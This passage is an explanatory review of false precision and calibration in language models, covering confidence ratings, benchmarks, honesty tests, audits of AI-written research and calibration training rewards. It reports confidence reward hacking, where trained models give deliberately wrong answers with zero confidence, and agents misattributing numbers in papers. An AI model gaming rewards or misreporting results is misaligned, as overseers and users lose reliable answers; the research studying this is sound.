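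A stated confidence of "95%" can be false precision. When GPT-5.2 gave this figure, it was wrong about one time in seven, and it seldom used neighbouring values such as 93 or 97. A reader may instead expect about one error in 20 and assume that the model could have chosen those other values. Rounding to the nearest 5 would be harmless if the rounded figure were about right. But "95" works more like a label for "fairly sure", and only a record of past answers can show how often such answers are correct.

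Confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better for every model when the researchers used a coarser scale from 0 to 20, which has as many values as there are multiples of 5 from 0 to 100. On a measure where 1 means that confidence carries all the available information, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. Unusual scales worked worse. Qwen3-30B gave a number clearly outside the range 21% of the time when asked for one from 3 to 38, which suggests that its ratings come partly from habit.

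In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested what these ratings measure. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". In four models that answered without extended reasoning, a correct answer had a higher numerical rating than a wrong one only 51% to 68% of the time, where 50% is chance. The probabilities of the answer tokens were higher for the correct answer 62% to 80% of the time.

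The ratings usually predicted whether the model would stand by its answer much better than they predicted whether the answer was right. A high rating therefore indicates that the model is unlikely to change its answer. Kumaran found a similar pattern in four models that did reason before answering. Gemma 4 31B, one of the models that answered without extended reasoning, gave a rating of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on one test, so its ratings there carried almost no information.

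Calibration has improved in some newer models, but it varies with the task. Researchers often measure it by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a human tester had the smallest gap. The gap was about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

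*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) used a similar measure on multi-step questions and found a gap of 25 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A 32-billion-parameter model was less accurate on the same questions but had a gap of only 13 points, so a more accurate model's confidence is not necessarily more reliable.

### Confidence in words

Language models, at least small ones, may overstate their certainty less in words than in numbers. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories, such as one about a pencil in a red, white or blue box. If the pencil isn't in the white box, it might be in the blue one, but it could also be in the red one. In 300 uncertain stories, the model overstated its certainty 14% of the time when it completed a sentence in words, 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when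 it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

The researchers then strengthened 20 features of the model's internal activity that push it toward words like "might". This corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences and 30 of 82 cases where the model should have answered "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings. The activity that produces cautious words seems to have almost no influence on the model's numerical ratings.

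The study tested one small model with its reasoning switched off, so larger models may behave differently. The researchers also counted every rating of 5 as overconfident, though a 5 could also have indicated certainty that the answer couldn't be known.

Words have a different drawback because readers may not attach the same probability to them. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions into probabilities. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but generally gave them higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people.

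Models are also worse at describing some kinds of uncertainty than others. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 at describing how likely an event was, but no model scored above 0.40 at describing how uncertain an estimate was. A model that replaces "37.4%" with "probably around a third" removes the surplus digits, but the reader still doesn't learn how wide the range is.

### How good forecasts and narrow ranges coexist

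Despite these results, the best AI systems now forecast nearly as well as professionals. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular contests between people and bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still held the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually.

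A forecaster can place its estimates well and still misjudge how far off they are likely to be. Suppose a bot's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and a person's follow one with a standard deviation of 10. The bot gives ranges that are too narrow, while the person's are exactly right:

| | 90% interval stated | Coverage | Average interval score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bot | Estimate ± 5 | 68% | 26.7 |
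| Person | Estimate ± 16.4 | 90% | 41.3 |
| Bot with corrected ranges | Estimate ± 8.2 | 90% | 20.6 |

The bot beats the person by a wide margin despite its poor coverage, because its estimates are much closer to the true values. Correcting its ranges would improve its score further. Coverage measures whether a forecaster's ranges contain the true value as often as the forecaster said they would, not how well it does against rivals. People also give ranges that are too narrow, as the petroleum professionals in Welsh and colleagues' reanalysis did.

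A model's probabilities can contain useful information even when they are badly stated. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) had models estimate each cancer trial's probability of being completed. DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from giving every trial the base rate. Fitting a curve that converts the stated probabilities into more realistic ones improved the score to 0.148.

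Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning forecasting bots combine several forecasts, adjust their calibration afterwards and limit extreme probabilities. The developer of the spring 2026 winner told Metaculus that the bot ran several searches in parallel, built a full probability curve for each numerical question and combined the results of repeated runs.

Combining forecasts also widens ranges that are too narrow, because the combined range includes the disagreement between the forecasts. For numerical questions, Metaculus averages the probability curves of the bots on a team. The variance of the result is the average variance of the individual curves plus the variance of their centers. If each bot's curve has a standard deviation of 5 and the centers have a standard deviation of 8, the combined curve has a standard deviation of √(5² + 8²), or about 9.4. Adding more bots doesn't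 help indefinitely. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest lost to the professionals by 12 points.

The contest provides little evidence about ranges. In spring 2026, 63 of the questions that both teams answered were yes-or-no questions and only 21 asked for a number on a continuous scale. The bots did better than the professionals on those 21 and worse on the other types, but Metaculus warns that the samples are too small for firm conclusions. The head-to-head score doesn't measure how often the bots' ranges contained the true value.

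An ordinary chatbot's ranges get none of these corrections unless the software around it applies them. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. If so, their estimates may soon be as good as a professional's, but the intervals in *CausalDS* suggest that their ranges will need separate attention.

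## How numerical honesty is tested

When a chatbot answers that 37.4% of choirs rehearse in a church, a tester could check whether the figure is right, whether the model believes it, whether it has a source, or whether the evidence supports all three digits. An answer can pass some of these checks and fail others. A lucky guess is right but has no source, while a figure copied correctly from a survey of 20 choirs has a source, but the sample is too small to support the decimal. Researchers have built many tests of accuracy and several of belief and sources, but apparently none of whether a number has too many digits.

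### Right, wrong and unanswered

Accuracy tests mostly use short questions with one correct answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, which has 4,326 such questions and counts correct, incorrect and unanswered ones separately.

A test can rank models differently depending on how it combines the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers. Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and on the same 50 questions each gets 40 right and 10 wrong. The cautious model declines the other 50, while the guessing model answers them all and gets 10 right and 40 wrong.

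| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong | 10 | 50 |
| No answer | 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 50% |
| F1 score | 53 | 50 |
| Right minus wrong | 30 | 0 |

The guessing model does better on accuracy and worse on the other two scores. F1, SimpleQA's main score, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It equals twice the number of correct answers, divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number attempted. A guess raises F1 on average only if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. The cautious model scores 53%, so guessing would raise its F1 only if more than about 27% of the guesses were right, and 20% of these were. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer, a case of the penalty rule described earlier, is stricter because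 a guess then raises the score on average only if its chance of being right is above 50%.

Models with similar F1 scores can still have very different error rates. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up SimpleQA and kept 1,000 questions for *SimpleQA Verified*. On these questions, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same F1 scores, 28.3 and 28.2. Claude got 19% of the questions right and 16% wrong, while Gemini got 28% right and 69% wrong.

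In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used the stricter score to test 36 models on 6,000 questions about law, health, business and other fields. The best model scored 4.8 out of 100. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

Scores have since risen sharply. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67. It gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong. That is more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, so even the leading model often answers when it should decline. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is third with 8%, presumably because it declines most questions, so a low share doesn't show that a model knows much.

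Neither SimpleQA Verified nor AA-Omniscience has separate scores for numerical answers. Haas and colleagues label each SimpleQA Verified question by answer type but report only overall scores, and Artificial Analysis breaks AA-Omniscience results down by subject.

### How markers treat surplus digits

Haas and colleagues require an exact match for small counts, but usually accept answers within about 1% for quantities up to 10,000 and within about 5% for larger ones. The marker accepted a model's answer that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, although the recorded number was 8,282. Under the marking instructions, "120,314" is correct for a target of 120,000, while "around 100k" counts as not attempted. These margins make the test a fairer measure of rough accuracy, but a model isn't penalized for adding digits it has no basis for.

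Jackson and colleagues count answers that are true but not at the right level of detail as partly correct, which earns zero points. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct. If a model could give the value only to the nearest whole number, guessing the decimal would be right about one time in ten and would score −0.8 on average. Answering "25" therefore scores better than guessing, but no better than "I don't know".

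The instructions are inconsistent about extra digits. When the target is 28 million, "28.1 million" is only partly correct because it gives more detail than required, but "100.2 million" is acceptable when the target is 100 million.

### Whether a model acts on the probability it states

A tester can compare what a model states with what it does, since nobody can look up what it believes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tried this on four medical tasks in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). They gave a model facts about a patient and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same facts and asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

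One test checks whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. For example, a model might state a 30% probability of illness for many patients but diagnose only some of them. If that probability reflects everything the model has worked out about the illness, the patients it diagnoses should turn out to be ill no more often than the others. If 45% of the diagnosed patients and 20% of the others were ill, the decisions would contain information missing from the stated 30%. The test requires no assumption about the relative weight the model gives to false diagnoses and missed ones.

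Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and all 16 combinations of model and task failed. The failures were often small. Predicting the illness from both the decision and the stated probability, rather than from the probability alone, reduced squared error by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama.

Rounding may explain some of this. If a model's estimate is effectively 27% for one patient and 33% for another but it writes "30%" for both, its decisions can still differ in the right direction. Models use only a few round values when stating their confidence, so a small failure isn't evidence of dishonesty.

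Decisions should also shift toward diagnosis as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In one, Llama on children with fever, they shifted away from diagnosis instead.

Passing both checks wouldn't prove that a model is honest. A model that always stated half the probability it acted on would pass, because halving a number loses no information. Yamin and colleagues also warn that a sophisticated model could misreport deliberately and still pass.

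### Separating lies from mistakes

A false number is a lie only if the model would give a different one when it had no reason to mislead. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, cite work showing that honesty, in the sense of stating what one believes, can be measured separately from accuracy. One way to do this is to ask a neutral question first and then put the model under pressure. Suppose 12% of a company's phones fail within a year, and a tester asks a model for the rate and later has it write an advertisement:

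| Answer to a neutral question | Figure in the advertisement | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 4% | A lie |
| 4% | 4% | An honest mistake |
| 4% | 12% | True, but not what the model had answered |

An accuracy test would treat the first two rows alike. But the comparison works only if the neutral answer is stable. If a model gives anything from 20% to 55% when asked about choirs, "37.4%" doesn't contradict any belief the model holds. The figure is still misleading because the decimal implies knowledge the model lacks, and a test for lies would not detect that.

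Asking a model how sure it is doesn't establish whether its numbers are honest either. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on questions whose evidence was buried in other material. Of 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence rating, 120 had a rating of 80 or more out of 100. Those ratings could reflect sincere mistakes or a habit of writing high numbers.

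### Rounding a claim and checking it again

Models also act as fact-checkers, comparing a claim with evidence. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, tested whether they still judge a claim correctly after its numbers change. They started with claims from fact-checking sites and asked models to label each one true or false. They then rounded exact figures, turning "1,025 dollars" into "about 1000 dollars", or replaced them with ranges, turning "25 percent" into "between 20 and 30 percent". A true claim stays true after either change, but many models became less likely to accept it:

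| Model | True claims accepted, original figures | Rounded | As a range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 72% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 83% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 69% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 75% | 73% |
| o3 | 76% | 75% | 78% |

Some figures couldn't sensibly be rounded, so the columns don't cover exactly the same claims, but this is unlikely to explain such large drops for the first three models. GPT-5 and o3, which reason before answering, hardly changed. If a developer used one of the weaker models to mark answers, the model would reject many honest approximations of figures that it would have accepted in exact form.

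When Aarnes and Setty altered figures to make claims false, most models did well on rounded numbers and ranges. GPT-5 rejected 94% of claims with a wrong rounded figure. Models did worst when Aarnes and Setty replaced digits with "#" signs. Without examples to learn from, no model labeled more than 26% of those claims false. A claim with its number hidden isn't clearly false, though, so this result counts less against the models.

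Impossible numbers can also sway model markers. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that adding impossible statistics to a description of sound research methods made it more persuasive to models, producing about 74% of the gain that valid statistics did. A marker that treats such numbers as a sign of quality is a poor judge of false precision.

### Auditing AI-written research

A number can appear in a source but refer to something else there. *NumTrace* (2026), which tests agents that answer questions about company filings, therefore checks three things separately: whether the digits and arithmetic match the source, whether the number refers to the same thing in the claim as in the source, and whether an authoritative source supports both.

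Alfaqeeh and colleagues audited papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote 15 research papers. The benchmark's own judge, a language model, had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity. To see what was wrong with the numbers, people traced 211 reported results from 18 papers back to the agents' files:

| What people found | Results |
| --- | --- |
| The number came from the result the paper described | 158 |
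| The number appeared only for something else | 47 |
| The number didn't appear in the files | 6 |

The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace, so 53 out of 211 isn't an error rate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents misattribute real numbers more often than they report numbers with no source. In one case, a paper credited a new method with the score of the method it was meant to beat.

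That conclusion may be too strong. The files contained so many numbers that 88% of deliberately altered figures also matched one of them. An invented number would usually have matched an unrelated entry and been counted in the second row. For example, one paper reported an overhead of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds. The running time may have been mistaken for the overhead, or the match may be a coincidence.

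Extra digits make a figure easier to trace because longer numbers are less likely to match by chance. A reported 0.9 might match hundreds of entries, while 0.8749 might match only one or two. An agent can round a figure for the reader and still allow this check by saving the full value in a file.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program that compares the words around a number with the labels in the files, and requires the number to fit better than slightly altered versions of it. It certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were correctly sourced. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the people, accepted nearly all the correctly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 others, while the program accepted 7. Most of the results the program didn't certify were correctly sourced, so a failed check is a reason to look again but doesn't prove there is an error.

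Agents that report directly from a database may do better. One of the researchers behind *DataSTORM* (2026), a system that writes such reports, checked 50 numbers from 18 reports. Of these, 43 (86%) matched the cited query result, five didn't, and two were unclear. With only 50 numbers, the match rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

None of these audits would catch a correctly calculated figure with too many digits. The auditing instructions in *PaperAnchor* (2026) count a number as wrong if the data give a different value at the printed precision. If 49 of 131 choirs rehearse in a church, "37.40458%" passes, because the division gives those digits.

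### Comparing digits with error

A search of research preprints found no benchmark that compares the significant figures models state with the size of their errors, though one may exist elsewhere. The basic measurement is simple. For a quantity with a known true value, the number of figures an answer supports is roughly

−log₁₀(|stated value − true value| / true value)

An answer with a 10% error is accurate to 1 significant figure, an answer with a 1% error is accurate to 2, and so on. Suppose a model gives the attendance at an event as 12,437 and the true number is 11,000. The error is 1,437, or 13%, so the answer is accurate to 0.88 significant figures, but the model gave five.

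| Answer | Figures stated | Error | Figures supported | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12,437 | 5 | 13% | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| About 12,000 | 2 | 9.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| About 10,000 | 1 | 9.1% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 11,040 | 4 | 0.36% | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Correct rounding can produce a surplus of up to 0.7, as when 1.05 becomes 1.1, so a test should ignore surpluses that small. It should also cap the supported figures at the number stated, because the formula gives infinity when an answer is exactly right. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) scores arithmetic in a similar way, by converting the relative error into the share of 15 significant figures that are right, but it doesn't compare that share with how many figures the model wrote.

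A single answer is weak evidence of whether a model's precision is justified. If a model's guesses follow a bell curve centered on 11,000 with a standard deviation of 1,700, about one guess in 20 will fall within 1% of the truth and seem to justify two or more significant figures. A large error can also mislead. The 12,437 might be an exact count from the previous year, in which case the model had evidence for the digits but used the wrong year.

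Averaging over many questions removes most of the effect of luck. When errors follow a bell curve around the true value, the number of supported figures varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of about 0.5, however large the errors are. The average over 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of about 0.05. A tester could then see whether a model writes more digits on questions where it is more accurate, as people do to a modest extent.

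The formula works only for quantities with a natural zero, such as attendance or weight. If a model dates a 1961 event to 1971, the error is 0.5% of 1961, and the formula gives a meaningless 2.3 significant figures.

### Asking the same question many times

A second comparison doesn't require the true value. The tester asks the same question repeatedly in new conversations, with random token sampling switched on, and measures how much the answers vary. Suppose ten answers about the event range from 8,750 to 14,300, with an average of 11,600 and a standard deviation of 1,700. Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives 0.15, which supports 0.8 significant figures. The model doesn't reliably reproduce even the second digit of its four- or five-digit answers.

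Wide variation across repeated answers is a good sign that a model is inventing a figure, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays. Agreement is weaker evidence that the figure is true, because a model may repeat a false figure it learned in training or write one out of habit, as the tuned Gemma model did with 17. A direct test would therefore need to compare the answers with each other, to measure how consistent the model is, and with the true figure, to check whether it is right.

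In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) use agreement between repeated answers to decide how specific a model's answer can be. They ask the model for a date or place 20 times and take the most specific value that at least 16 answers share. If the answers give different birthdays for Einstein that all fall in 1879, the result is "1879". For numbers other than dates, the spread of the answers would work better than agreement after rounding, because close answers such as 14,900 and 15,100 become 10,000 and 20,000 when rounded to the nearest 10,000.

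### Giving credit for coarse answers

The test that comes closest to measuring false precision scores dates and places by their level of detail. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, had already proposed marking both "August 4, 1961" and "1961" as correct answers to when Barack Obama was born, with credit for the more informative one. Ellinger and Groh add a penalty. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level of detail, no answer scores 0, and a correct answer scores

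log(W/w) / log(W/w₀)

where W is the width of the range before anyone answers, w is the width of the answer, and w₀ is the width of the finest possible answer. For dates, W is 1,000 years and w₀ is one day. A correct day scores 1, a correct year 0.54 and a correct century 0.18. A model that is certain of the year should add the day and month only if it has more than a 77% chance of getting them right.

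Without special instructions, the models Ellinger and Groh tested often gave too much detail. Ministral 3 3B got 38% of birth and death dates right. When the researchers shortened its answers to just the year, 75% were right. The same change raised the share for the larger Gemma 4 31B from 50% to 83%. Part of the gain may come from people whose records give only a year, because the marker counts a more specific date as wrong when it can't confirm it.

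The same formula could score percentages, with W at 100 points and w₀ at 0.1. Assume again that every tenth of a point from 20.0 to 55.0 is equally likely to be the true share of choirs:

| Answer | Chance of being right | Score if right | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37.4% | 0.3% | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 37% | 2.8% | 0.67 | −0.95 |
| 40%, to the nearest ten | 28% | 0.33 | −0.62 |
| Between 20% and 55% | 100% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
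| Between 0% and 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 |

The honest range is the only answer with a positive score, and "between 0% and 100%" scores zero. These scores depend on choices such as the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1, "40%, to the nearest ten" would average 0.02 rather than −0.62. A user who needs only a rough figure may value that answer more than either score suggests.

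## Training models to match precision to evidence

Researchers have trained language models to state honestly how confident they are in their answers and to hedge when those answers vary. Apparently no one has published an attempt to train a chatbot to choose how many digits to write, although at least one developer asks for this in the rules for its models.

### What developers ask for

The most explicit rule is in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI asks models to use round numbers and words such as "about" for quantities they are uncertain of, and to give ranges where appropriate. For example, a model asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age may answer "over 100" or "100-150", but not "127". OpenAI also tells models to leave out inessential details they are unsure of, which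 would cover surplus decimals.

Another of OpenAI's examples seems to break this rule. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, OpenAI recommends the answer "approximately 6,972,807", from a web search, and considers 6,109,644, from the 2022 census, unacceptable because it is probably out of date. The two figures differ by 14%, far more than a population normally grows in three years, and only their first digits match. "Between 6 and 7 million" would follow the rule better.

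OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. It gives only the order, but when a model should hedge also depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes. If the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −2 points, an answer with probability p of being right scores an average of 3p − 2 points if confident and 1.8p − 1 if hedged. The model should then decline to answer if p is below about 56%, hedge between 56% and 83%, and answer confidently above that.

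OpenAI's models should not express uncertainty as percentages or confidence intervals unless someone asks. This keeps answers readable, but it leaves a range like "100-150" without a stated probability. Qin and Andriushchenko found that models' ranges missed the true value more often when the prompt didn't name a confidence level.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says more generally that Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has, or create false impressions through "misleading implicature". The ".4" in an invented "37.4%" is an example of such implicature. Anthropic also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people.

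Models may not follow a norm even when it is written down. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced tests of how well models follow OpenAI's rules.

### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

One way to teach hedging is to train a model on its own answers, with hedges added to match how much those answers vary. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used these steps:

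1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with random sampling switched on.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. This share is the model's confidence in the answer.
3. Choose a hedge that people associate with that level of confidence, such as "possible" for 40% to 55%, "likely" for 55% to 70% or "certain" above 90%.
4. Have another model work the hedge into the answer.
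5. Train the original model on the hedged answers.

This training doesn't require knowing the right answers. Making the examples for 5,654 questions took 15 hours, and training each model took about 2.5 hours on one processor.

The researchers then measured how closely the certainty of a model's wording matched its confidence. They averaged the results over ten bands of confidence, so that common confidence levels didn't dominate. A perfect match scores 1. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its wording overstates its confidence by an average of 0.5 across the bands. The table shows the scores for OLMo 2 13B, a small open model. The training questions came from PopQA, one of the three question sets.

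| | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Original model, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Asking for uncertainty helped only a little. Fine-tuning helped much more, and cost between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points of accuracy.

This method has no reward for the model to exploit, but it measures whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are true. If a model gives the same false figure every time, the method will train it to present that figure as certain.

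The method also needs adapting for numbers. If a model gives ten different answers to the choir question, each contradicts the other nine, so each gets a confidence of zero. The hedge for zero confidence is "impossible", so the model would learn to write that it is impossible that 37.4% of choirs rehearse in a church. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the fine-tuned model actually gave an almost equally unhelpful answer, that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley.

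A better training example would give an answer coarse enough to include most of the samples. Suppose the ten answers are 24%, 29%, 31%, 33%, 35%, 37%, 38%, 42%, 47% and 53%. Eight of them fall between 25% and 50%, so the model could learn to give that range. Ellinger and Groh's rule for dates works similarly.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can use the right answers as well. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and used the reward

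c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when q, the model's stated chance of being right, equals p, its true chance. It then equals p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

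Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions about short passages. For each question, they removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it, so the model had to learn to be less confident when evidence was missing. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration gap | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration gap |
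| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The 3-point gap does not show that the model can tell which of its answers are right. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated a confidence of 62.1% would have no gap. Its Brier score would be 0.621 × 0.379, or 0.235. The trained model scored 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model trained only on correctness, so most of the improvement could have come from learning how often it was right overall.

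This reward also doesn't remove surplus digits. If the marker accepts only the exact figure with one decimal, the best response to the choir question is still a guess such as "37.4%", with a stated confidence of 0.3%. If the marker accepts any true statement, the best response is "between 0% and 100%", with a confidence of 100%. To get a useful answer, the developer also has to reward the model for being informative.

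Later work builds on the same idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the model's confidence in its reasoning to the reward, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach to distributions over several answers. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five reward functions for training a forecasting model. One is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome. This would be minus infinity if an event happened after a forecast of 0%, so the paper sets a floor of about −6.9, the natural logarithm of 0.001. With this floor, a forecast of 0.01% receives the same penalty as one of 0.1% if the event happens, so the reward doesn't discourage overconfident forecasts below 0.1%.

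### Rewards that favor wrong answers

The Brier score alone would be a bad reward, because a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer on purpose with a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They worked out which combinations of correctness and confidence prevent it. The table shows the expected reward for a model that gives its best answer and its true confidence:

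| Chance of being right | Minus the Brier score | Correctness minus the Brier score | Correctness minus twice the Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 under all three rewards. Under the last one, the model therefore does better by giving such an answer whenever its chance of being right is below 50%.

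Tan and colleagues trained small models with these and other rewards. On questions like those Damani and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-3B got these shares right:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus the Brier score | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

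On one set of questions, doubling the weight of the Brier score cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of mathematics problems, its accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty. On two other sets, the doubled weight did little or no harm, so the theory shows when a model could gain by giving up but not whether it will learn to. With the ordinary weight, accuracy on all four sets stayed within about 2 percentage points of the accuracy from training on correctness alone.

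The risk is greater with logarithmic scores, whose penalties have no upper limit. Tan and colleagues describe an earlier method, *Rewarding Doubt*, that uses a logarithmic score with a capped penalty and treats accuracy as secondary. In their own experiments, training with a logarithmic score and no reward for correctness reduced accuracy to almost zero.

They leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with 100% confidence or guess with confidence near zero. For the choir question, a range would be better than either, but they score every answer as completely right or wrong. They suggest partial credit as future work.

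### Rewards for ranges

Qin and Andriushchenko propose training models with the interval score, calculated on logarithms. A search of research preprints found no published attempt to do this with a chatbot. The closest is *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026), which samples several numbers from the model and rewards them as a group.

The group's score is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It is the average distance from the samples to the true value, minus half the average distance between two samples drawn at random with replacement. A lower score is better. Each sample's reward is how much the score would worsen without that sample.

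Suppose the true share of choirs is 41%, and the model's four samples are 30%, 32%, 34% and 50%. The group's CRPS is 5.13.

| Sample | Distance from 41% | CRPS without it | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 11 | 4.33 | −0.79 |
| 32% | 9 | 4.56 | −0.57 |
| 34% | 7 | 5.22 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 9 | 8.11 | 2.99 |

The 50% sample is further from the truth than the 34% sample, but it earns a much larger reward because all the other samples are too low. This reward teaches the model to spread its answers as widely as its uncertainty warrants, whereas rewarding each number for its own accuracy would push all the samples toward the same value.

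A user who asks a model once sees a single number, with no sign of how much its answers vary. To show that, the software would have to collect several answers and report their range. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) avoids the need for repeated answers by fine-tuning Qwen3 models to predict 99 quantiles, the values that divide a distribution into 100 equally likely parts. A program can then get a range from them for almost any level of confidence. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) scores numerical forecasts on their median and their 50%, 80% and 90% ranges together, and this score could also be used as a training reward.

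A model can game even a good scoring rule for ranges if the developer caps the penalties, for example to stop a few wild misses from dominating training. Suppose again that every share of choirs from 20% to 55% is equally likely. An honest 90% interval is then 31.5 points wide.

| Range | Coverage | Average interval score | Average score with a limit of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31.5 points wide | 90% | 33 | 30 |
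| 14 points wide | 40% | 77 | 23 |

Lower scores are better, so the limit makes the narrow range the better choice, even though that range misses the true value 60% of the time. Using logarithms reduces the need for a limit because it keeps questions about very large quantities from outweighing the others.

### Losses that measure numerical distance

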